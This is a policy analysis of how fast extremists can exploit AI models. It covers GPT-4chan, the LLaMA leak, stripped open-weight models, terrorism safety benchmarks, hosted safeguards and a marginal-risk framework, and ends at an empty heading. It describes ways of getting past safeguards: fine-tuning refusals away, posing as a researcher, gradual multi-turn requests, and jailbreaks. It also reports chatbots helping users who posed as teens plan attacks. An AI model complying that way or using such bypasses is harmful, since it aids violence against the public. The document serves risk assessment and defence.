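In June 2022, nine months before the LLaMA leak, an AI researcher and YouTuber released a model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight base model, on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, many of the board's users express racist, white supremacist and antisemitic views. The model learned to write like them. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) put the training data at 3.3 million threads. Bots running the model then wrote more than 30,000 posts on the same board in a few days. Users were confused at first, but they soon recognized the bots by the number of posts.

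The work took roughly three months, judging by messages on the researcher's chat server. He called the project a prank and had no deadline, so this is only a loose guide to how fast someone could do it. GPT-J had no refusals to remove, so he worked on giving the model a particular voice. The project might have taken longer if someone else hadn't already collected and published the posts.

People downloaded the finished model more than 1,400 times before the site that hosted it blocked access, and others had posted copies elsewhere. The researcher argued that he had added little, since existing models could produce the same abuse. The Gradient's writer answered that a model already tuned for hate speech leaves less work for the next person who wants to build a bot. The researcher withheld the code that posted to 4chan and pointed out that most websites require logins, which would defeat his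 method. Downloaders therefore avoided the three months of development but still had to find a way to get the model's output in front of people.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. A download link appeared on 4chan seven days later, on 3 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, published the following week, said that fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill, but that people could already use it to produce spam or disinformation.

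Some people got the files quickly. An independent AI researcher, shawwn, described the first days in an interview with The Verge on 6 March. His download from the leaked link was going to take more than 16 hours. He found a working link to Meta's own server among the files that had already arrived, and he was experimenting with the model within about half an hour. Meta shut that link down within two hours of his publicising it, and a replacement copy was online about 90 minutes later.

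Getting good results took longer. For several days people on Twitter agreed that LLaMA was poor and posted examples of its rambling output. The default settings in the software Meta had supplied were causing the problem. Around 5 March, two days after the leak, shawwn corrected them and the output improved immediately. He said that making this fix took specialised knowledge that most users lacked.

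LLaMA was still awkward to use because the user had to write the start of a sentence and let the model finish it. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, called this "an enormous usability problem". In his interview, shawwn guessed that a research group would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or so, and certainly within ten years.

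A week later, on 13 March, a team at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that followed instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Alpaca* that they had fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, in three hours on eight data-centre graphics cards, for less than $100. Five of the students who built the model then compared its answers with those of an OpenAI model on everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times.

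Alpaca appeared ten days after the leak, but the 17 days since Meta's announcement are a fairer measure of its speed, because the team credited Meta for releasing the model to researchers. The team also needed a hosted OpenAI model, which it used to write the 52,000 examples for less than $500, most of the total cost. In this case, hosted access helped people alter a released model faster.

Taori and colleagues said they had not designed adequate safety measures for Alpaca. They held back its weights while they consulted Meta, but published the training examples and method, which they acknowledged could help bad actors build harmful models. They later closed the public demonstration, partly because their content filter wasn't good enough.

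Meanwhile a software engineer had connected LLaMA to the chat platform Discord so that members of his server could send it requests. They soon got it to produce racist text, including a ranking of ethnic groups, as Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* reported that March. The article quotes a member's message from a Thursday, so the bot was running between 6 and 27 days after the leak, and two weeks is a reasonable guess.

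The chatbot ran on a home computer with two consumer graphics cards. It couldn't tell Vice who had won the Second World War, and its maker admitted that nobody could hold a conversation with it. He had adjusted the software that picks each word because Meta's version produced a lot of nonsense. The chatbot produced hateful text in response to users' prompts. He said OpenAI had burdened ChatGPT with thousands of rules, "and LLaMA has none".

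Chat models deliberately stripped of safeguards came later. Featherless (2023), a service that runs open-weight models for customers, lists one built on the smallest LLaMA model and dated 18 May 2023, 76 days after the leak. Others may have come out earlier, so the first took at most 76 days to appear.

### Testing the two-week claim

Siegel thought amateurs on 4chan had learned to alter LLaMA in the two weeks ending on 17 March. That timing is plausible for people with technical skill. Willison reported that by 13 March enthusiasts had the smallest version running on a phone and on a hobbyist's miniature computer, though extremely slowly, and that Stanford had already taught it to follow instructions.

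The screenshots he relied on are much weaker evidence that 4chan users had done something comparable. Vice reported that ordinary requests on Discord were enough to make the model produce hateful text.

The leak itself may also have mattered less than he assumed. The engineer behind the Discord bot said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If so, one approved user could have let hundreds of people prompt the model without any leak, since Vice counted more than 350 members on his server.

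Siegel doesn't say when 4chan users made their characters on the hosted service Character.AI, so his article doesn't establish whether those or the LLaMA chatbots came first. The LLaMA leak may not have saved any time for someone making a chatbot that recites bigoted stereotypes.

Siegel's claim is weakest for the removal of refusals. LLaMA had none to remove until someone turned it into a chat model that declined requests. Siegel mentions "entirely uncensored" chat models that could advise a user on joining Islamic State, but he wrote this on 7 June, 96 days after the leak. The record supports an estimate of about two weeks for getting LLaMA to run and produce hateful text, and up to eleven weeks for a chat model with its refusals removed.

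### The releases of 2026

Developers now usually publish a version that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Someone who wants a chat model without the refusals no longer has to build the chat model first, which by itself removes much of the delay seen in 2023.

The most precise recent dates are for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026), Alibaba published it at 15:00 UTC on Friday 14 August. A copy without guardrails appeared on Saturday, between 9 and 33 hours later, and a compressed version for home computers followed on Sunday. By Monday people had downloaded the Saturday copy 4,285 times.

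EnGenious is a weak source. It sells audits of AI systems and argues in its blog post that companies need them. The post is also inconsistent, giving one day in its timeline and two in its introduction. EnGenious also claims that a stripped version of a strong model usually appears within a week, but offers no data. Nobody else appears to have confirmed the dates, although they are specific enough to check.

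Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, but there is no reliable date for the first copy stripped of its refusals. Claims that one appeared within a day or two rest on weak sources. Stripped copies of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 were public by November, when Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested how well several methods removed the two models' refusals. The first stripped copy of Gemma 4 therefore appeared at most about seven months after the model's release.

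Kimi K3 has an exact release date, 27 July 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone has stripped the full model.

| Starting point | What followed | When | Interval |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Start of work on GPT-4chan, early 2022 | Model trained on forum posts | 3 June 2022 | about 90 days |
| LLaMA announced, 24 February 2023 | Leak of the weights | 3 March 2023 | 7 days |
| LLaMA announced, 24 February 2023 | Alpaca, which follows instructions | 13 March 2023 | 17 days |
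| LLaMA leaked, 3 March 2023 | Discord bot prompted into hate speech | A Thursday in March 2023 | 6 to 27 days |
| LLaMA leaked, 3 March 2023 | Chat model without refusals | By 18 May 2023 | at most 76 days |
| Gemma 4 released, April 2026 | Stripped copies | By November 2026 | at most about 7 months |
| Kimi K3 weights released, 27 July 2026 | No dated stripped copy | – | unknown |
| Qwen3.8-27B released, 14 August 2026 | Stripped copy (weak source) | 15 August 2026 | 1 day |
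| Qwen3.8-27B released, 14 August 2026 | Compressed stripped copy (weak source) | 16 August 2026 | 2 days |

The table's rows describe different jobs, done by people with different skills and reasons, so they don't show a steady fall from 90 days to one. The closest comparison is between the stripped LLaMA chat model and the stripped Qwen model, but even there the first 76 days include the time someone needed to build a chat model.

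### Growing output

The number of stripped models is better documented than how quickly any one of them appeared. 10a Labs found that originals rose abruptly once a tool had automated the work, from about 89 a month to about 338. The tool accounted for none of the originals in October 2025 and for 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. The number of accounts that had published a stripped model rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Most of those who stripped a model by fine-tuning before the tool appeared did so only once, while slightly more than half of those who used the tool went on to publish another.

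NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, reported that in May 2026 the same site listed more than 6,000 models stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. This tenfold rise is consistent with 10a Labs' finding that monthly output almost quadrupled, because NPR compared running totals for a single method and 10a Labs compared monthly rates for all of them. NPR's total may also include compressed copies, which 10a Labs counted separately.

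Removing a model's refusals has also become quick and inexpensive. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers used 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to get Meta's Llama 2 to comply with nearly every request it had previously refused. By May 2026, according to NPR, the automated method could take as little as a few minutes. The head of the AI security company Alice told NPR that the software runs on a laptop costing about $400. He must have meant for small models, since larger ones wouldn't fit in the laptop's memory.

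A rise in the number of altered models doesn't prove that they appear sooner after release. If 300 people strip the same popular model in a month, the 299 later copies don't help someone who already has the first. But one detail in the 10a Labs data suggests that new models now get attention quickly. A single account used the automated tool on models from 72 families in 79 days, almost one family a day. At that pace, one enthusiast could keep up with most notable releases.

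### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the usual time between a model's release and the first copy stripped of its safeguards. Sokhansanj comes closest. He collected 8,608 listings of models apparently altered to weaken their safeguards and plotted how many appeared each month up to August 2025. The number seemed to jump after major releases, including Llama 2 in July 2023 and a Mistral model that October. He takes this as a sign that established groups were ready to work on each new model. Growth slowed later, when fewer notable base models were coming out.

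Monthly totals don't show whether a delay was one day or three weeks. His collection also includes models labelled for role-play, some of which may never have had their refusals removed.

Sokhansanj and 10a Labs both recorded the date on which each altered model appeared, so someone could calculate the delay after the original's release. The calculation would have to include released models that nobody had altered. Otherwise it would repeat the bias in the anecdotes, because people write blog posts about models altered over a weekend but not about models that nobody altered.

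Even a good average would cover only the time until an altered version is uploaded. Researchers and hobbyists made the fastest dated alterations, and nothing suggests that any of them was an extremist. An extremist still has to hear about the altered model, choose it over others and get it running, which may take a day or a year, or may never happen.

### A first copy may not work well

A model uploaded as "uncensored" may still refuse requests, or agree and then answer badly. The uploader usually does the testing. For the Qwen3.8 copy, the uploader reported that the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 99% to zero, and that scores on general tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. If those figures are right, the copy was fully usable within a day.

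Such figures may be unreliable because uploaders often count refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases of apology. A model can avoid those phrases and still give nothing useful. Young mentions one unreviewed comparison in which a phrase search found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a second AI model reading the same answers found more than 33. In his own tests, the two methods agreed on average but differed by about seven percentage points for a typical model.

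Young edited five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer one, and tested them on 972 harmful requests not used in the editing. With established methods, the newer model's refusal rate after editing ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. One attempt on Gemma 4 made the model refuse more often than it had before editing. Each result came from an automated search limited to 100 attempts, so someone who kept trying might do better.

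The 20 altered models in Sokhansanj's sample complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered ones. He counted partial answers as compliance, so the share of complete answers was probably lower. Smaller altered models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones.

A model's willingness to answer is also a poor guide to its ability. Young cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing refusals can also damage a model, and Hadley regards the process as uncertain for the largest models. The first altered copy will probably be good enough for a user who wants insults or slogans. A user who wants reliable technical answers may have to wait for a better copy, and may not be able to tell when he has one.

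### Training a model in an ideology

The one-day figure for Qwen3.8 applies only to the removal of refusals. A model altered this way will write a racist speech on request, but its output doesn't consistently favor one viewpoint, and it will write the rebuttal just as readily. GPT-4chan was altered differently: its maker trained it on a forum's posts, so it reproduced the forum's tone and views.

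That kind of work depends mainly on the training text. The Alpaca team trained its model in three hours, but only after finding a way to produce 52,000 examples, and GPT-4chan's maker could start from an existing collection of posts. A movement with a large archive of its own writing already has most of the material, while a small group might have to assemble it. GPT-4chan's three months are a single case from 2022, and someone with current tools could probably do the same work faster, though nobody seems to have timed it.

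A user can also tell a stripped model to speak as a committed believer, repeating the instruction at the start of each session. The 4chan users who created characters on Character.AI did roughly this, without changing any weights. This method takes minutes, though the model may drift out of character in a long conversation. Extremists who find the result good enough don't need to spend weeks on training.

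### Large models move the delay to running

Most stripped models are small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion weights, and a typical listing was 15.8 gigabytes. A file that size takes about 21 minutes to download over an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second, and the model then runs on a good personal computer. Altering such a model used to be the slow step, but other people now do it within days, so little delay remains.

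Kimi K3 is about a hundred times larger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte download. Downloading it over the same home connection would take about 35 hours, which is slow but not a real obstacle. Running it is much harder, because holding the weights in memory would take at least 20 of the graphics cards that Stanford used for Alpaca, and the model needs additional memory to work.

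Few private individuals own such equipment, but they can rent it. In 2023, shawwn quoted $2 an hour for one of these cards. At that rate, 20 would cost about $40 an hour, or $960 a day. A funded group could afford that for short periods, but it would also need someone who could make 20 cards work together, and the rental company would have a record of the customer and the payment. Whoever first strips the model faces a similar bill, because they have to load the weights to edit them. This may be why small models have attracted most of the effort. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights.

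Most people who use K3 will do so through a hosting company. On the day Moonshot released the weights, seven companies were selling access through one online marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's price. Their customers don't need their own hardware, but they don't get the privacy of a local copy. Few hosting companies seem to offer uncensored models. When Sokhansanj checked the same marketplace in October 2025, he found one among 529 models.

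Developers sometimes shorten the delay themselves by publishing smaller versions of a large model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained to imitate it. People who couldn't run R1 could download one of these the same day, though the smaller models gave weaker answers.

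## How far hosted access holds an extremist back

A hosted model runs on the provider's hardware, so a user can send a first request minutes after opening an account, without downloading 1.5 terabytes or renting 20 graphics cards. Any delay comes from the provider's controls. A provider can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, log conversations, ban accounts, fix a weakness for every user at once, and withdraw the model. These controls don't affect someone privately running a copy with its safeguards removed.

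### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In early experiments with extremist text, the hosted model was quicker to use. In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested GPT-2 while OpenAI was publishing its weights in stages. They collected writing from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadism, anarchism and Marxism) and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each collection. Each copy could then write new propaganda for its ideology.

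OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, only through hosted access. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, from the same institute, tested it in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) and got similar or better text without fine-tuning. They put a few samples of extremist writing at the start of a request, and the model continued in the same style. A propagandist no longer had to collect many texts or train a model.

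Much of that saving came from the model itself. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and someone holding its weights could have prompted it in the same way. It also had no refusal training at the time, and OpenAI relied largely on vetting applicants. McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's precautions were strong and worried more about unregulated copies of the technology. Providers have since opened their services to almost anyone and trained their models to refuse harmful requests, so the delay an extremist faces now depends heavily on how hard those refusals are to get around.

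### How often models refuse terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (1 July 2026) announced pilot results from the organisation's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a standard set of requests based on the ways terrorists might use AI. The pilot covered 27 models from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Four were closed and 23 were open-weight, including two stripped copies that outsiders had made and posted.

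The organisation had listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and the pilot covered 26 of them. Each test was one written question in English and one answer. If the model refused, the testers did not reword the question or try a jailbreak. They did vary the stated purpose between tests. The user said he wanted to cause harm, gave no reason, or claimed to be a researcher.

The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers, about 92 for each model. The models refused outright in 57% of them. Another 15% began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a tester who read only the opening lines would have counted 72% as refusals. The testers judged the help in around a third of all answers to be usable and better than web search results.

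Changing a request's stated purpose from harm to research, which a user can do in seconds, raised compliance from 17% to 42%, even though the technical content stayed the same.

Those two percentages include the stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model received the same number of requests, and the stripped ones complied equally often whatever the stated purpose, then the 25 models with intact safeguards complied with about 11% of openly harmful requests and 38% of those presented as research. On that estimate, falsely claiming to be a researcher more than tripled the chance that one of these models would comply.

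Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting a gun. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about keeping an operation secret or having an AI agent plan it. Hadley attributes this to developers building safeguards around the questions they expected. If so, someone planning a knife attack may meet few refusals and have little reason to look for a model with its safeguards removed.

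### Why open against closed was not the dividing line

Claude and Falcon3 were the safest models in the pilot, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Two Mistral models ranked at the bottom alongside the two stripped models. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed was not what separated the safer models from the less safe ones.

That conclusion applies only to unmodified models, because an open-weight model's score doesn't predict how a copy will behave once its safeguards are removed. Among these models, who developed the model mattered more than whether its weights were public.

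The evidence for the comparison is limited, because four closed models can't represent all hosted services. Each model also answered only three or four questions on each kind of misuse, too few for a reliable score on any one kind. Most of the models were open-weight, so the average effect of claiming to be a researcher may not hold for the closed ones.

The pilot probably understates what a persistent user can get from one conversation, because a real user who meets a refusal can reword the request, continue the conversation or try a known jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism therefore regards its results as a minimum. But the pilot may overstate how long he could keep going on a well-monitored service. It tested only how models replied to single questions, whereas a provider can also look at what a customer does over time, and might close an account sending 92 questions about terrorism before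 it had sent them all.

### The October round

By October 2026 the organisation had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, some of which began with the user declaring himself a terrorist. Three in five models failed, but the pass mark was strict. CBS News explained that a model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100.

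Under such a rule, a model can fail while refusing almost everything. Suppose 200 of the requests concern mass-casualty subjects, and a model has an independent 1-in-200 chance of answering each one completely. It would then have a 63% chance of failing. The strict rule makes sense for subjects where one answer could do great harm. But because the rule is so strict, the share of models that fail doesn't show how much time an ordinary extremist would spend getting past refusals.

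The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that every model stripped of its safeguards failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, while the altered copy answered them in detail. Because both versions started from the same training, this comparison shows the effect of removing safeguards better than a comparison of different models would. However, the drop in score measures the model's willingness to help, and a model that small may give detailed but wrong answers.

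The overall failure rate combines results for stripped and intact models, so it can't show whether hosted models did better than released ones. It also doesn't show that models became less safe after July, because the organisation used a different measure and a much larger set of models.

Meta replied that it evaluates its models for safety and prohibits harmful uses. The main public site for sharing models said that it regularly removes content that breaks its rules, but that some of the organisation's recommendations could harm open research. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the organisation had found more than 29,000 entries on that site in September promoting models without censorship or safety measures. This is well above the 12,360 that 10a Labs counted up to March. The difference doesn't measure growth, because an entry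 advertised as uncensored is not necessarily a working stripped model.

### Ten hosted chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that monitors online hate, and CNN tested ten chatbots that people already have on their phones. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked for help with violent attacks, including school shootings and bombings. According to the results, released on 11 March 2026 and reported in The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, with advice on targets and weapons. Perplexity and Meta AI helped most often.

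Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also tried to talk the user out of violence in 76% of its responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven of the test cases.

The centre's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said a user could move "within minutes" from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed plan. If he is right, most of these services barely delayed users, even one who appeared to be a child. But the researchers assessed only the answers and did not test whether the plans would work. Google objected that the test had used an older model, and said its current one gave nothing actionable beyond what a library or the open web contains.

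All ten chatbots were hosted services, so the study doesn't compare hosted access with downloaded models. It does show that some hosted services hold an extremist back much more than others. Several providers are lenient, so an extremist whom Claude turns away can switch to another chatbot and would probably get help there for the purposes tested. While that is the case, one provider's strict refusals delay him only briefly.

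### Open models against two from OpenAI

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared open and hosted models in *The Safety Divide*. Researchers sent ten requests to each of 17 open models, ten times per request, for a total of 1,700 answers. Among other things, they asked for arguments for Holocaust denial, instructions for explosives, and the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city together with the nearest gun shops. They also tested two hosted models from OpenAI.

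ADL combined three measures into a score out of 100: how often a model refused, how often it used a disclaimer to get round its own rules, and how often its answer contained harmful content. The best open model in the main results, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 84, and the worst, Google's Gemma-3, scored 57. OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75.

ADL concluded that open models have weaker safeguards, and most of the open models it tested scored below the hosted GPT-4o. But two models from one company are a poor basis for a claim about hosted models in general, especially when the newer one scored below Phi-4, an open model. OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 99, higher than either hosted model. ADL left it out of most of the results because it refused nearly everything, so its score was a poor measure of how well it handled difficult subjects.

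The scoring method may explain part of GPT-5's low result. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give partial or general answers in some cases where GPT-4o would have refused. ADL's software looked for words associated with violence, crime or hatred, and an answer explaining why a conspiracy theory is false may contain many of the same words as one promoting it. The researchers also reviewed answers by hand, but accept that they may have misclassified some. They call the study exploratory and did not design it to be fully reproducible.

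A harmful answer could also be useless. The models gave harmful responses to 44% of the requests about synagogues and gun shops, but many of the addresses were wrong. The model that refused least often was a very small one from DeepSeek, and part of its output was nonsense, so an extremist using it would have had to check everything it produced.

The pilot and ADL's results together suggest that an extremist gains little by downloading a model and using it unaltered. Some unaltered open-weight models refuse as often as hosted ones, and he has to set them up himself. Downloading helps him by letting him use an altered copy and avoid controls that work outside the model.

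### Filters, logs and bans

A filter can catch an answer that the model should have refused. The provider can also make a filter stricter without retraining the model, although a stricter filter blocks more legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, many users complained that its safeguards were too broad, as the company acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

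A provider that hosts a model can use its logs to notice a pattern across many requests, though logs don't stop the first useful answer. Even if the model never refuses him, an extremist who asks only harmless-looking questions to avoid attention works more slowly than one who can ask for exactly what he wants.

A provider that finds dangerous use can ban the account. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account linked to an 18-year-old who, eight months later, killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The Star reports that the company banned the account over concerns about use linked to violent activity. It did not tell the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The family of a badly injured girl has sued OpenAI over that decision.

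The case concerns mass violence with no stated extremist cause, but extremists face the same control. OpenAI noticed the account long before the attack. Banning it left the owner free to act and to use other services. A ban barely delays a user who can register again with another email address. It hinders him much more if the provider recognises him when he returns or tells the police. A list of banned extremist accounts, however long, wouldn't show how many accounts the provider had missed or how many banned users had come back.

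### Repair and withdrawal

Meta said after the March chatbot tests that it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem the researchers found. Users did not have to install anything, because they were all using a model on Meta's servers.

Anthropic's Fable 5 is an example of both repair and withdrawal, and it supports Hadley's point that governments have leverage over hosted models. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, a government order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity model on which Anthropic had built it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

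The government was worried about hacking. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and it reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) also links the suspension to cybersecurity. The suspension is therefore evidence that a provider can withdraw a model quickly, but not that anyone has withdrawn one because terrorists were using it.

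Before restoring access, Anthropic added a filter aimed at the reported technique. *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* (2026), a blog post by the software company Valletta Software, says the filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Whatever the exact figure, someone who relied on that technique in early June would have had to find another one in July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Anthropic also promised to report malicious activity to the government under the agreement that ended the controls. If other providers made the same promise and kept it, the authorities would be more likely to hear about a ban like the one before Tumbler Ridge.

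The suspension would have done little to slow an extremist who wanted propaganda or general planning advice, because Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed online. Withdrawing a model matters only if it can do something that no other available model can. If a dangerous ability existed only in the newest hosted model, taking that model offline for 19 days would have kept the ability from everyone outside the company for that long.

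### What it costs to keep trying

A persistent attacker may get past even strong safeguards. Anthropic said that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber abilities. But it suspected that no model could yet resist jailbreaks perfectly. An extremist needs only one answer, and a narrower jailbreak could be enough to get it. Researchers have also weakened the safeguards of hosted models through the fine-tuning services that some providers sell.

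A simple calculation shows how refusals and bans work together. Suppose a user keeps rewording a request, and each attempt has a probability *p* of getting a useful answer. Each refusal carries a probability *b* that the provider closes the account. The chance that he gets the answer before he loses the account is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose each refusal carries a 2% chance of a ban, a figure assumed here for illustration. If the model answers 42% of attempts, the pilot's average for requests presented as research, the user gets an answer before a ban 97% of the time, usually within two or three tries. The threat of a ban barely matters because the user rarely gets enough refusals to trigger one.

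If the model answers only 1% of attempts and the ban rate stays the same, the user gets his answer before a ban about a third of the time and would go through three accounts on average. On his own computer, he would need 100 attempts on average with an intact copy of the same model, or perhaps one with a stripped copy, and nobody could stop him.

Real attempts are not independent. A user learns from each refusal, and copying a jailbreak that someone else has published may save him the whole search. The provider may also become more suspicious with each attempt. But the calculation suggests that monitoring helps most where refusals are already strong. On the more lenient services in the March tests, a user would often have got his answer before being refused at all, so the provider would have had no refusals to notice.

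This also helps explain why writers disagree about whether the same hosted models hold extremists back. Getting general advice about a target from a lenient chatbot may take minutes. Getting repeated help from a leading model with something its provider watches closely could take far longer, but nobody in these tests measured how long. Tech Against Terrorism stopped after one answer, and ADL repeated its requests without rewording them.

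### Hosted access to stripped models

Third parties now take open-weight models, remove the refusals and sell hosted access to the result. Their customers avoid the developer's safeguards without having to run a model themselves.

10a Labs describes one company that offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio. Its catalogue includes well-known models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as others that it advertises as uncensored. The company paid an established maker of stripped models to produce one from a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, and reports that the result refuses 2.2% of requests. Sending this model a million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words, cost 20 cents. A model for uncensored role-play cost 50 cents for the same amount.

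At those prices, cost is no obstacle to someone writing propaganda. The customer also doesn't need a powerful computer or any knowledge of how to run a model. In the invented leaflet example, the privately run stripped model took nine days: one to download, six to get running and two to produce the leaflet. Someone renting a stripped model would skip the download and setup. If it wrote no better than the private copy, the first leaflet would take about two days, compared with four using the safeguarded hosted model.

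Such services complicate the comparison between released weights and hosted access. The customer uses a hosted model, but the seller could offer it only because Mistral had published the weights. Counting the service as hosted access would hide the release's contribution, but it would be just as misleading to assume that the customer has the privacy of someone running his own copy.

The weights of a commercially hosted model may also circulate. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of a model that one company had commissioned, and 77 software projects that used either that model or the company's hosted service. Closing the service would therefore cut off the customers who depended on it, but not the people who had downloaded a copy of the model.

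Convenience seems to drive much of this use. The number of new applications built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began months before the automated stripping tool appeared, and 10a Labs links the increase to a catalogue that lets developers install a model with one command. It classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as hacking and fraud, but didn't count extremist uses separately.

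Few mainstream services offer models with their refusals removed, so an extremist may have to search for a seller. But he needs to find only one, and a company that advertises that its model won't refuse has little commercial reason to turn customers away because of what they ask.

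## Whether a model adds to what is already available

An extremist who gets hold of a stripped model has saved no time if a library or an ordinary chatbot would have served him just as well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to check for this. Their framework for marginal risk compares open-weight models with older technology, closed models or some other reference point. It asks an analyst to do six things:

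1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One study had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet.

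Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves, with opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, even though people had faked such images with Photoshop for years. Users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share that version with people who lacked the skill to make it. The existence of an older way to cause the same harm therefore doesn't prove that a release adds no risk.

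The framework doesn't compare a release's benefits with its risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has foreseen. It also leaves the choice of reference point to the analyst. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are inherently safer, so anyone comparing a release with hosted access has to consider how well the provider's safeguards work.

### The uplift from one release

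For extremists, the question comes down to a subtraction:

uplift from a release = help an altered copy gives − best help available without the release

The last term is the best the same person could get in the same time from web searches, older released models, and hosted models as people manage to use them in practice. If the result is negative, the release adds nothing, because nobody has to use it.

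In an invented example, a person with no training has a week to write a plan, which experts mark out of 100. Using an altered copy of a newly released model, he would score 45.

| Alternative (invented figures) | Score | Advantage of the new model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web searches | 20 | 25 |
| Hosted model, after refusals | 35 | 10 |
| Older stripped model | 42 | 3 |
| Hosted model, if it never refused | 60 | −15 |

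The formula gives an uplift of 3 points because the older stripped model is the best alternative he can use. Comparing the release only with web searches would give 25 points, and assuming that users can get all the information a hosted model contains would give zero.

If no older stripped model existed, the uplift would be 10. If the hosted provider then tightened its safeguards until users got only 15 points of help, web searches would become the best alternative and the uplift would rise to 25. A release therefore matters more when hosted access is stricter. Small steps also add up, and Özcan and colleagues worry about this moving target. Ten releases in a row that each add 3 points raise the total by 30, although no single developer has added more than 3.

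The hosted figure is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how much of a model's ability a user can access despite its refusals. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. That rate comes from developers' own tests of one kind of attack, so it is only a rough guide.

Klempner reports that in February 2026 his company, Alice, tested several flagship models using only ordinary conversation. In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with dangerous biological materials at every stage, because each request seemed a small step from the one before. A user who can do this gains little from a copy of a weaker model with its safeguards removed. But Alice sells safety services, and one session doesn't show how often the approach works.

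### Comparing answers with a web search

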